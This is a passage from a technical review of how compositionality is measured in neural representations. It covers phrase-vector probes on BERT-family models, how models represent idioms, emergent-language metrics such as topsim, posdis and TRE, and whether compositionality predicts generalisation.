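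A phrase therefore has several vectors, which the researcher has to reduce to one. Liu and Neubig did this in two ways. In the first, they averaged the token vectors in the last layer. In the second, they used the vector of a single token, which was the special token at the start of every text for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the last token for GPT-2.

They compared several rules, which they call probes, for predicting the phrase vector $r(x)$ from the vectors of its left part $a$ and right part $b$. The simplest were $r(a) + r(b)$ and either part alone. The affine probe,

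$$\hat r(x) = \alpha_1 r(a) + \alpha_2 r(b) + \beta,$$

has two learned weights and a learned constant vector $\beta$. They also tried this rule without the constant, and a small neural network. Multiplying the parts element by element worked so badly that they dropped it.

The affine probe usually came closest. For BERT, it gave the left part a weight of 12 and the right part a weight of 20, so its prediction for "green eggs and ham" is 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus the constant. The size of these weights means little because the error measure, cosine distance, ignores length, but their ratio shows that the right part counted for more. The probes for the other models also tended to weight the right part more heavily, though the ratio varied by model.

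The raw similarities were extremely high because these models' vectors lie in a narrow cone. With RoBERTa's special token, predicting the phrase from its left part alone gave a cosine similarity of 0.9985. As a control, Liu and Neubig therefore also compared each prediction with the vector of a randomly chosen phrase. The error ratio is the predictions' average distance from the right phrase divided by their average distance from a random one, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance.

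| Model and vector | Left part alone | Right part alone | Addition | Affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, special token | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa, special token | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa, special token | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| BERT, average | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
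| DeBERTa, average | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2, average | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

(The published figures for GPT-2's last token are identical to BERT's in the first row, presumably by mistake, so the table omits them.)

The correction changes the results more than Liu and Neubig's summary suggests. To four decimal places, the affine probe is best in only three of these seven rows, though they write that it still performs best in most cases. It did barely better than chance on DeBERTa's special token, despite a raw cosine similarity of 0.9997. In four rows, using the right part alone comes within 0.02 of the affine probe. Since that rule ignores the left part, it doesn't compose anything, so much of the predictability comes from the phrase and its right part having similar vectors.

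This is expected because English syntax trees tend to branch to the right. The left part is often a single short word such as "in", "to" or "he", and the right part contains almost everything else.

Averaging strengthens this effect. In a model where context has no influence, each token has the same vector wherever it appears. Ignoring special tokens, the average for the four words of "in the old house" is then exactly one quarter of the vector for "in" plus three quarters of the average for "the old house". The phrase vector is a weighted sum of its parts' vectors, even though the model has not combined any meanings. Averaging would also explain why longer phrases were much more predictable with averaged vectors (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), since removing one word from a long phrase hardly changes its average.

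The affine probe clearly beats the right part alone for the averaged vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so the left part contributes something there. A more informative test would compare phrases that share a right part, such as "old house" and "new house", and check whether the probe predicts the difference between their vectors.

### Comparison with human judgement

Liu and Neubig next asked whether the phrases the probe predicted well were the ones people consider compositional. They matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, to keep grammar and frequency from influencing the answer. For example, they paired "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). They agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66, where 1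 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The correlations between these ratings and the probe's accuracy ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. Only those for RoBERTa's two kinds of vector (0.19 and 0.14) and BERT's average (0.13) were statistically reliable. (This count again excludes GPT-2's last token, because its reported p-value of 0.027 doesn't fit a correlation of 0.009.) In pairs of an idiom and its matched phrase, the best representation, RoBERTa's special token, identified the idiom about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

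The annotators also rated how much each part contributed to the phrase's meaning, and Liu and Neubig checked whether the phrase's vector was closer to the more important part. Most representations scored below 50%, and the best reached 53%. For example, people thought "noble gas" was mostly about gas, but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to "noble". The formula printed in the paper counts a success when the more important part is farther away, which is probably a notation error. If it isn't, most scores would be slightly above chance instead of slightly below, and the vectors would still barely reflect which part matters more.

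The results for particular kinds of phrase were mixed. Names of people, places and organisations were less predictable than other phrases in every case except RoBERTa's special token, which makes sense because a name doesn't describe its bearer. But phrases like "the way", which are highly compositional, also scored low with the special-token vectors. Among name pairs, "Dr. Volgelstein" ranked near the top with RoBERTa's special token and "Alexander Hamilton" near the bottom. Hamilton is famous, so his score may reflect what the model learned about him specifically more than how the name is built.

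### Why a predictable vector can belong to an idiom

Part of the mismatch comes from the task, so it isn't enough to conclude that these models treat idioms as literal. Liu and Neubig told their annotators to consider the idiomatic meaning of any phrase that had both readings, but the models received each phrase without any context. "Kick the bucket" can also describe someone kicking a bucket, and a vector for that literal meaning should be predictable from the vectors of the parts.

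A phrase vector also encodes much more than meaning, including which words occur and how they fit together grammatically. All of this can be predictable even when the meaning isn't. Suppose the vector for an idiom equals its compositional prediction plus a component at right angles to it, a tenth as long, that carries the figurative meaning. The cosine similarity between vector and prediction is then

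$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.995.$$

By this measure the idiom looks almost perfectly compositional, yet a later layer could read the small component and act on it.

Experiments that intervene inside a model suggest something like this happens. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 245 idioms, mainly in Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters (adjustable weights). It gave the model unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A continuation like "old" or "sick" fits dying, while "angry" or "mad" fits kicking a container. For each idiom, the study added up the model's probabilities for 20 figurative and 20 literal continuations.

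They then disabled one component at a time by replacing its activations on the idiom's tokens with an average over all the idiom sentences. The early layers mattered most. Disabling attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) in layer 1 lowered the figurative total by 0.30 and raised the literal total by 0.16. After layer 4, disabling components on the idiom's tokens had almost no effect.

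In the reverse experiment, Oh and colleagues copied activations from the idiom sentence into a literal paraphrase about kicking a container. On average, the figurative total rose by 0.17 and the literal total fell by 0.29, while copying randomly chosen components changed each total by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58. They also traced two routes to the final prediction, one favouring the figurative reading and one the literal reading, and concluded that both readings remain available. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) also reports that some attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, are often active across different idioms.

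If a model can represent an idiom's literal and figurative meanings together, we can't determine from a single reconstruction error whether it has captured the figurative one. The error can be low even when both meanings are present, and it may be high for reasons unrelated to figurative meaning, as with "Alexander Hamilton".

Idioms also differ in whether their figurative meaning divides among their words. In "spill the beans", it does, since "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to a secret, though these aren't the words' usual meanings. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) counts an idiom as decomposable if changing its words systematically changes the vector of the whole expression, and if the influence of individual words is partly traceable in the result. This is a weaker requirement than predicting the phrase's vector from the ordinary vectors of its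 words, and it suits idioms like "spill the beans" better.

### Ranking phrases with a bottleneck

*Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (Dankers and Titov, 2023) measures compositionality without choosing a formula such as addition. It uses a Tree-LSTM, a network that follows a sentence's syntax tree upward, computing each phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. Following the tree doesn't guarantee compositionality, because a large enough vector can carry information about every word up the tree and let the network combine it only at the top. Dankers and Titov therefore train a second network with a bottleneck that limits how much information each phrase can pass on. A sentence's score is the distance between the two networks' representations of it. The restricted network takes the place of the explicitly compositional model in TRE.

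They tried three bottlenecks. One penalises the amount of information in each vector, another randomly switches off units during training, and the third reduces the number of units, for instance from 150 to 25.

To check the method, Dankers and Titov used sums with brackets, such as (4 + (3 − 0)), and planted exceptions in them. A 0 in the right half of an expression took the value of the expression's first number. Here 0 counts as 4, so the answer is 3 instead of 7. For an ordinary sum, the network needs only the result of each bracket, but for an exception it also has to store the fact that the bracket contained a 0. These exceptions made up 12% of the training data.

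The unrestricted network learned to handle the exceptions fairly well, which shows that a tree-shaped network does not have to process its input compositionally. The bottleneck increased errors far more on the exceptions than on ordinary sums. Ranking the expressions by the distance between the two networks placed the exceptions towards the end, as intended.

They then applied the method to film reviews, where the task was to classify a sentence from very negative to very positive. Positive sentences made of positive parts ranked as more compositional than average. Sentences whose parts had the opposite sentiment to the whole ranked as less compositional, as did sentences with idioms or sarcasm.

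The result for idioms and sarcasm is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels came from an earlier collection of sentences chosen for their difficulty: three leading sentiment classifiers had performed poorly on them. A smaller or noisier network will probably differ more from a large one on any difficult sentence, whether or not composition is what makes it difficult. Comparing two unrestricted networks trained from different random starting points could measure this effect. If they also disagreed most on idioms and sarcasm, the bottleneck's ranking would partly reflect how difficult the sentences are.

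The ranking was still useful in practice. When training data were scarce, training on sentences from the compositional end of the ranking gave better results than training on those from the other end. In another test, an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, correctly classified 50.5% of the most compositional sentences and 39.4% of the least compositional. For RoBERTa, the gap was only three percentage points. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that the ranking depends on the syntax trees supplied and that they had no human labels of compositionality to check it against.

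### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Liu and Neubig's experiment on the internal vectors of current large language models. The closest study is *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025), in which Nagar, Rawal and colleagues compared BERT with commercial embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. Their main data were 8,956 English compounds, including "bookstore", "hamstring" and "hotdog". Like Liu and Neubig, they took the vectors of the parts from the models.

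Simple addition did surprisingly well. Across the three newer models, its predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to the compound's actual vector, compared with 0.87 for ridge regression, a linear rule with many learned weights. The table gives the results for addition. "Separation" compares the distribution of these similarities with the distribution for random pairs of compounds, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The last column is the correlation with people's ratings of how predictable each compound's meaning is.

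| Model | Cosine similarity | Separation | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.29 | −0.11 |

BERT has the highest raw similarity and by far the lowest separation because its vectors are crowded together. The newer models match human ratings better than BERT does, but a correlation of 0.28 explains only about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Andreas's FastText vectors explained more of the variation on a different set of compounds.

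Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", and found that addition predicted them just as well (0.86 for Mistral, against 0.85 for real compounds). They conclude that compositionality comes from a model's architecture and not from its training, but this doesn't follow. The test shows that the models didn't need to have seen each compound before, but they still learned from data how to represent "zoo", "dough" and their combinations. A model may also receive "zoodough" as pieces that closely resemble its two words, so that the compound and its parts share most of their input. Invented words can hardly have idiomatic meanings, yet they scored almost the same as a list that includes "hotdog", which raises doubt about whether the test detects idiomatic meaning. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*,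 say that addition alone is not enough for some cases, including compound nouns of this kind.

Other recent studies examine generative models but don't try to rebuild phrase vectors. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) reports that models are more likely to interpret an idiom correctly if they rate it as more compositional. In English, Qwen2.5-32B's average rating was 43% higher for idioms it got right. This may mean that the model works out transparent idioms from their words, but knowing what an idiom means also makes it seem more transparent, which could explain the higher ratings.

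Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the internal vectors of Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 with the models' answers. One task was to judge whether a phrase with an adjective implies the same phrase without it, as "new record" does but "alleged thief" does not. Linear classifiers recovered the right answer from the internal vectors better than chance, usually best in the middle layers. The models' own answers were erratic. The score of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 78 to 18 after it was trained to follow instructions, although the signal in its internal vectors remained stable.

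Dhar and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between compositional representations and compositional behaviour. However, three different models scored exactly 78.49 on this task, and five scored exactly 33.33 on another, which is what one would expect if they gave the same answer to every question. Their low scores may therefore reflect the prompts more than the models' compositional ability, which would explain at least some of the divergence. The evidence from internal representations is also inconclusive, because a classifier can learn that "alleged" usually blocks the inference without the model having combined "alleged" with "thief".

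## How do measures based on distances or symbol counts differ from TRE?

TRE and the phrase probes both predict a representation from its parts and measure the error. Researchers who study emergent languages, the codes neural networks develop when they have to communicate to solve a task, usually check instead whether similar inputs get similar messages, or whether each symbol goes with a single attribute. These checks are quick, but each suits codes of one form and can give a poor score to a code that follows equally strict rules of another form.

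### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity, or topsim, is the correlation between distances among inputs and distances among their messages. Brighton and Kirby introduced it in 2006, and Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 papers, call it widely used. If $m(x)$ is the message for input $x$, then

$$\text{topsim} = \rho_S\big(d_{\text{in}}(x, x'),\; d_{\text{msg}}(m(x), m(x'))\big)$$

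over all pairs of different inputs. Here $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. The distance between inputs is often the number of attributes that differ. The distance between messages is usually either the number of positions with different letters (Hamming distance) or the smallest number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other (edit distance).

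Suppose a network writes "a" for red, "b" for blue, "c" for circle and "d" for square, with the colour first. The messages for the four objects are "ac", "ad", "bc" and "bd". Any two messages differ in as many letters as their objects differ in attributes, so topsim is 1. If the network reverses only the message for the blue square, to "db", that message's distances from "ad" and "bc" rise from 1 to 2 and topsim falls to 0.5, although every letter still has the same meaning.

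Edit distance can lower topsim even for a perfectly regular code. If "a" and "b" mark the two values of each of four attributes, then "abab" and "baba" describe objects that differ in all four attributes. But their edit distance is only 2, because moving the first letter to the end turns one into the other. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) therefore reports topsim as a fraction of the score that a perfect code gets on the same objects. This correction can be large, since a perfectly regular language that Conklin (2025) generated for comparison in *Information Structure in Mappings* had a topsim of only 0.62.

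Researchers must also choose how to measure the distance between inputs. For images, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes two usual options: counting the attributes that differ, or taking the cosine distance between the network's vectors for the images. The cosine version needs no labelled attributes, but a high score then means only that the messages follow the network's image vectors, which may not separate colour from shape.

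### What a low TRE implies about distances

Andreas proved in Proposition 1 that TRE is connected to distances of this kind, using a tree edit distance $\Delta$ between derivations. Two different primitives are at distance 1. The distance between two trees is the smallest total obtained by either adding up the distances between their matching branches or dropping a branch, which adds the number of primitives in that branch. For example, a red circle is at distance 1 from a red square and 2 from a blue square.

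If every input has a TRE of at most $\epsilon$, then for any two inputs

$$\delta\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le \Delta\big(D(x), D(x')\big) + 2\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for instance, the vectors for the red circle and the red square can be at most 1.2 apart. The result holds under three conditions:

- The fitted vectors of any two primitives are at most 1 apart.
- Each of these vectors is at most 1 away from the identity element of the composition function (for addition, the zero vector).
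- Composition does not magnify distances, so $\delta(a * b,\, c * d) \le \delta(a, c) + \delta(b, d)$.

The conditions on the primitives amount to choosing a unit of length. Addition with straight-line distance meets the condition on composition.

The proof goes from $f(x)$ to its compositional prediction, then to the prediction for $x'$, then to $f(x')$. The first and last steps are each at most $\epsilon$ long. The middle step is at most $\Delta$, because replacing one primitive moves the prediction by at most 1 and the condition on composition lets us add these bounds. Combining the three steps requires the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. Neither cosine distance nor squared distance satisfies it, so the proposition doesn't cover the cosine scores in Andreas's experiments.

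The proposition sets only an upper limit. Inputs with very different derivations can still have similar representations, so a low TRE does not guarantee a high topsim. Andreas's example is a system that represents arithmetic expressions by their results. It represents the four sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1 as 0, 1, 1 and 2. This system is exactly compositional, with a TRE of zero. But 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 differ in both branches, as do 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, yet the first two sums have the same representation and the other two have representations as far apart as possible. The two cases cancel, and topsim is exactly 0.

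A perfect topsim doesn't guarantee a low TRE either. For example, a model could represent the red circle as (1, 0, 0.5), the blue square as (−1, 0, 0.5), the red square as (0, 1, −0.5) and the blue circle as (0, −1, −0.5). Objects that share an attribute are about 1.73 apart and the others are 2 apart, so topsim is 1. But the best additive model leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, because the four points don't lie in a plane, as they would in an additive code.

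### Counting symbols

Chaabouni and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 that apply to single symbols instead of pairs of messages. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute. Let $I(s_j; c)$ be the mutual information between the symbol in position $j$ and attribute $c$, and let $H(s_j)$ be the entropy of that symbol, the average number of bits it takes to specify it. Then

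$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; c_1^j) - I(s_j; c_2^j)}{H(s_j)},$$

where $L$ is the message length and $c_1^j$ and $c_2^j$ are the attributes about which position $j$ carries the most and the second most information. The sum skips positions that always contain the same symbol.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, ignores order. It replaces the symbol in a position with $n_w$, the number of times that symbol $w$ occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary $W$:

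$$\text{bosdis} = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} \frac{I(n_w; c_1^w) - I(n_w; c_2^w)}{H(n_w)}.$$

The table applies these measures to four invented codes. The last column gives the share of variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained when the letter in each position is encoded as a one-hot vector.

| Code | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis | Unexplained by addition |
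|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | ac | ad | bc | bd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared letters | aa | ab | ba | bb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Free order | ac | da | cb | bd | undefined | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Switching | ac | ad | bd | bc | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

In the shared-letters code, "a" means red in the first position and circle in the second. Bosdis is 0 because a message with one "a" could be a red square or a blue circle. In the free-order code, every letter has one meaning, but either attribute can come first. All six pairs of messages differ in both positions, so the distances between messages don't vary and topsim has nothing to correlate. In a grid this small, the additive model fits no better than it would on average for random vectors, but it would fit perfectly if each message were represented by its letter counts.

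In the switching code, "c" means circle after "a" and square after "b". Anyone who knows this rule can read every message, yet topsim is negative and the other scores are mediocre. Addition is also a poor composition function for this code, though a more flexible one could fit it.

Papers can also use the same name for different formulas. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) credits posdis to Chaabouni and colleagues but divides by the larger mutual information instead of the position's entropy. Suppose a position has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.1 bit is information about colour and the rest is noise. The original formula gives 0.1, and the modified one gives almost 1.

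### Scores based on conditional entropy

The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ for someone who knows $Y$. It is zero if $Y$ determines $X$. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, use it for networks whose meanings and messages are both strings of bits. For each meaning bit $m_i$, they find the message bit $s_{j(i)}$ that leaves the least uncertainty about it, and compute

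$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(m_i \mid s_{j(i)}\big).$$

If several meaning bits have the same best message bit, the one with the closest fit keeps its entropy and the others are assigned the maximum entropy, 1. The score is therefore 1 only if every meaning bit has its own message bit. In the switching code, the first letter determines the colour but neither letter alone gives any information about the shape, so the score would be 0.5.

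Conklin uses conditional entropy to separate different ways in which a language can be irregular. Synonymy is the uncertainty about the symbol given the meaning, and homonymy is the uncertainty about the meaning given the symbol:

$$\text{synonymy} = \frac{H(\text{symbol} \mid \text{meaning})}{\log n_{\text{symbols}}}, \qquad \text{homonymy} = \frac{H(\text{meaning} \mid \text{symbol})}{\log n_{\text{meanings}}}.$$

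Each score is calculated at the position where the entropy is lowest, then averaged over the language. Two other scores measure how freely word order varies and how much different roles, such as subject and verb, share positions. All four scores range from 0, for a regular language, to 1.

Conklin argues that topsim and posdis measure regularity, which is not the same as compositionality. Natural languages are compositional despite irregularities such as synonyms in English, the unrelated meanings of "bank", and the several word orders Basque allows. In experiments first published with Kenny Smith in 2023, Conklin trained pairs of networks to communicate sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", with 25 possible words for each of the three roles. Over 20 runs, the smallest networks had an average topsim of 0.21 and an average posdis of 0.24. Despite these low scores, even the run with the freest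 word order had a recognisable structure, in which the verb was most likely to affect the start of the message, the subject the middle and the object the end. It is less clear that the languages were fully compositional, since Conklin infers this from the networks' success on new sentences.

The scores also don't separate the kinds of variation as cleanly as their names suggest. In the free-order code above, "a" is the only letter for red, so there are no synonyms. Conklin's formula still gives the code a synonymy of 0.5, because at any one position, "a" appears for one red object and another letter appears for the other.

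### When one part changes how another works

The meaning of "blue circle" is the intersection of two sets, blue things and circles. Korbak and colleagues call a language trivially compositional if all its meanings combine like this. "Biggest apple" doesn't work this way, because the biggest apple is not one of the biggest things. Similarly, a good cook need not be a good person. Korbak and colleagues call languages with more complex rules of this sort non-trivially compositional. They meant the six more complicated of their handmade codes to be non-trivially compositional, and used them to test which measures could detect this.

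| Language | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive | A letter names a colour in first position and a shape in second | "dd" is a blue square |
| Negation | "!" reverses the symbol after it | "ax" is a blue box, "a!x" a blue circle |
| Context-sensitive | The message names only the attributes that the situation calls for | A blue square is "e", "c" or "ec" |
| Entangled | The symbols encode colour number minus shape number, and their sum, both wrapping round after 9 | Colour 6 and shape 7 give 9 and 3 |
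| Rotated | The same without wrapping, with 10 added to the difference | Colour 6 and shape 7 give 9 and 13 |
| Diagonal | One symbol encodes the sum, the other tells apart objects with the same sum | Colour 1 and shape 2 give 3 and 2 |

Korbak and colleagues compared seven measures. Besides TRE, topsim, posdis and bosdis, they included context independence, which is

$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} P(w_c \mid c)\, P(c \mid w_c),$$

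where $w_c$ is the symbol that most strongly indicates concept $c$. This score is 1 if each concept has its own symbol, and synonyms lower it. Another measure, conflict count, assigns each position to an attribute and counts how often a symbol occurs without its usual meaning. It requires as many positions as attributes, so it is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive languages. The remaining measure was the accuracy of a newly trained network on messages it had not seen.

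Almost all the measures gave high scores to the plain colour-and-shape language and low scores to the two languages without structure. Topsim, posdis, bosdis, context independence and conflict count detected compositionality only in the simplest non-trivial cases, such as negation and order-sensitivity. Only TRE gave high scores to all six non-trivial languages. It used the rule with two learned matrices, which in this setting is no more powerful than addition.

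The definition of triviality makes sense only if the basic meanings have to be colours and shapes, a restriction that Korbak and colleagues don't spell out. Without it, the first symbol in the entangled language could mean "any object with this difference", and the second "any object with this sum". The message would then refer to the intersection of the two sets, which would make the language trivially compositional. If a symbol can stand for any set of objects, the same is true of any unambiguous code of fixed length, even a random one. TRE has the same difficulty when the composition function is unrestricted, except that here the meanings of the parts are unrestricted.

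TRE's success also depends on how Korbak and colleagues measured error. They did not use the absolute differences of Andreas's experiment but cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct symbol a high probability. A program normally gets these probabilities from scores, with the highest score giving the most likely symbol. Consider the second symbol of the rotated language, $s = d_1 + d_2$, where $d_1$ is the colour number and $d_2$ the shape number. Let the colour contribute $2sd_1 - s^2/2$ to the score of each possible symbol $s$, and let the shape contribute $2sd_2 - s^2/2$. The total,

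$$2s(d_1 + d_2) - s^2,$$

is highest at exactly $s = d_1 + d_2$. Multiplying all the scores by a large number brings the cross-entropy close to zero, so an additive model can reproduce this symbol almost perfectly. With absolute or squared differences it can't, because the coded symbols themselves don't add up. Even cross-entropy doesn't rescue addition for the switching code, where the scores needed for the four objects contradict one another.

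TRE did better than the other measures partly because the researchers could adapt it. Topsim can also be adapted by changing its distances, but the formulas for posdis and bosdis assume a particular form of code. Because the languages were handmade, the experiment shows which structures the measures can detect, but not whether trained networks develop them.

### Current practice

Topsim is still a common choice. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) calls it a widely used proxy for compositionality, and the 2026 papers on frozen language models and on rule detection both report it. Many researchers now add other scores. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) notes that topsim doesn't account for free word order, and also reports synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent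 Communication* (2025) adds measures of whether a language joins separate pieces, as in "walk" + "ed", or fuses several meanings into one form, because the usual scores don't measure this directly.

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CtD*, report five measures for the same languages. In one experiment, networks described objects with five attributes, such as colour and material, using five words. The best language had a context independence of 1.000 and a bosdis of 0.975, but a posdis of only 0.033. Posdis was low because the sender picks the words that best match the object and sends them as an unordered collection, so position carries no meaning. A researcher who had computed only posdis would have concluded that a nearly perfect code had no structure.

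Bosdis and context independence can also differ widely, even though their correlation across all the experiments was 0.86. When the same method described pairs of handwritten digits, context independence was 0.929 and bosdis was 0.260. This is probably because any digit can appear on the left or the right, so the word for "7" carries similar amounts of information about both positions, and bosdis depends on the difference between those amounts.

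Another problem is that a symbol need not be a word. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) searches for the smallest meaningful units in emergent languages and finds that many consist of more than one symbol. If "ab" means red and "ba" means blue, counting letters can't distinguish them, although the code is perfectly regular. Researchers can avoid this by first finding the units and then applying the measures to them.

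The table sets out what each measure takes for granted.

| Measure | Parts | Rule | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topsim | Attributes, or any distance between inputs | None specified, but similar inputs must have similar codes | Pairs of strings or vectors |
| Posdis | Attributes | One attribute per position | Strings with a fixed order |
| Bosdis | Attributes | One attribute per symbol, in any order | Symbol counts |
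| Context independence | Attribute values | One symbol per value, with no synonyms | Strings, with order ignored |
| Conditional entropy (De Ponte) | Meaning bits | One message bit per meaning bit | Strings of bits |
| Conditional entropy (Conklin) | Roles and their values | One symbol per value, in a fixed position | Strings in which each value occurs often |
| TRE | A derivation for every input | The researcher's choice | Strings or vectors, with each part in several combinations |

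## Do networks with more compositional representations generalise better?

Researchers often measure compositionality because they expect it to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that researchers in the field see compositionality as a precondition for a language to generalise at scale, but that several papers had found languages that generalise without it. Compositionality scores correlate with generalisation in some experiments, but in most of these the networks also differ in other ways that could explain the correlation.

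### One hundred pairs of networks

Andreas tested the claim with the message-sending networks described earlier. The speaker describes two objects, and the listener has to name both attributes of each. The two networks earn a reward of 1 for a fully correct answer and partial credit for a partly correct one. Andreas trained 100 speaker-listener pairs from different random starting weights and in each run withheld a third of the possible scenes from training.

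TRE correlated with the gap between training and test reward (r = 0.50), so pairs with more compositional messages lost less reward on new scenes. But TRE also correlated with reward itself (r = 0.57), so these pairs tended to earn less reward overall. Andreas attributes this largely to the trivial codes mentioned earlier. A pair whose speaker always sends the same message earns similarly little reward on familiar and new scenes, so its gap is also close to zero.

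Trivial codes do not fully explain these correlations. Among the runs with a test reward above 0.5, the correlation with the gap was 0.6 and the correlation with reward was still 0.38. Some of these speakers may have used milder versions of the same strategy, such as sending one message for several similar scenes.

Andreas also picked out two languages that generalised about equally well despite different TREs.

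| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| TRE | 4.30 | 2.96 |
| Training reward | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Test reward | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Andreas concludes that a low TRE is by no means necessary for good generalisation, but the example supports only a weaker claim. One wrong character adds 2 to the distance, so even language B's error amounts to about one and a half wrong characters out of four. Both languages are also ambiguous. In language A, for example, "oopp" describes both a red circle with a blue circle and a red circle with a blue square. The comparison shows that a moderate difference in TRE need not affect generalisation, but neither language is close to compositional or generalises especially well.

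### Recognising classes from a description

Sylvain and colleagues found a much stronger relationship in zero-shot image classification, where a network has to recognise classes that were absent from its training images. The network receives a list of attributes for each new class, such as the wing colour of a bird species. They trained image networks from scratch with several objectives, since pretraining images might have included the test classes. They then froze these networks and trained a small second network to match image vectors with class attributes.

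Their TRE ratio is the error for real attributes divided by the error for random ones. Lower ratios went with more accurate recognition, with correlations of −0.90 for birds, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes. They suggest that the relationship was weakest for scenes because the scene attributes are averages over a class, so a given image may not show them.

However, the TRE ratio and the classification test overlap. A low TRE ratio means that attributes predict an image's vector well, and the classifier works by matching image vectors with attributes. A correlation between the ratio and accuracy is useful for choosing a network for this task, but it is weaker evidence about how networks handle new combinations in general. The networks also had different training objectives, which could have affected the TRE ratio and the accuracy separately. Some had to reconstruct every pixel, including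 the background, while others learned to distinguish classes.

Sylvain and colleagues also compared two ways of combining patches. One averages the vectors of all the patches in an image and classifies the result, and the other classifies each patch and averages the answers. For the networks with more local representations, averaging the vectors worked better, especially on birds. This is evidence that combining patch vectors helps, but it doesn't show that a lower TRE ratio would help, because patches are not attributes.

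### Languages that generalise with low scores

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic case against a link between compositionality and generalisation in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. Their inputs had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and the listener had to reconstruct every value. They withheld 10% of the combinations from training and, to exclude trivial codes, analysed only the speaker-listener pairs that got more than 99.9% of the training inputs right.

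The number of possible inputs predicted test accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.86. The result also held with the number of training examples fixed, so having more training data does not fully explain it. Test accuracy depended on each value appearing alongside many different values of the other attributes.

Compositionality scores did not predict accuracy in the same way. Chaabouni and colleagues tested 141 settings separately, and topsim, posdis or bosdis correlated significantly with test accuracy in only four. However, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They normally ran each setting ten times, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass their threshold of p < 0.01.

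In a setting with two attributes of 100 values each, individual languages with more than 98% test accuracy had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topsim scores from 0.11 to 0.64. A language therefore does not need a high posdis or topsim score to generalise well on this test.

One of these languages shows how a network can generalise with an imperfect code. It had a posdis of 0.70 and used three positions, although two would have been enough. Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled the symbols in some positions across messages and measured what the listener could still recover. The listener recovered the first attribute 89% of the time from the third position alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second position alone. The first position was almost useless by itself, but it resolved the remaining ambiguities when combined with either of the others, raising accuracy on the relevant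 attribute to 100%.

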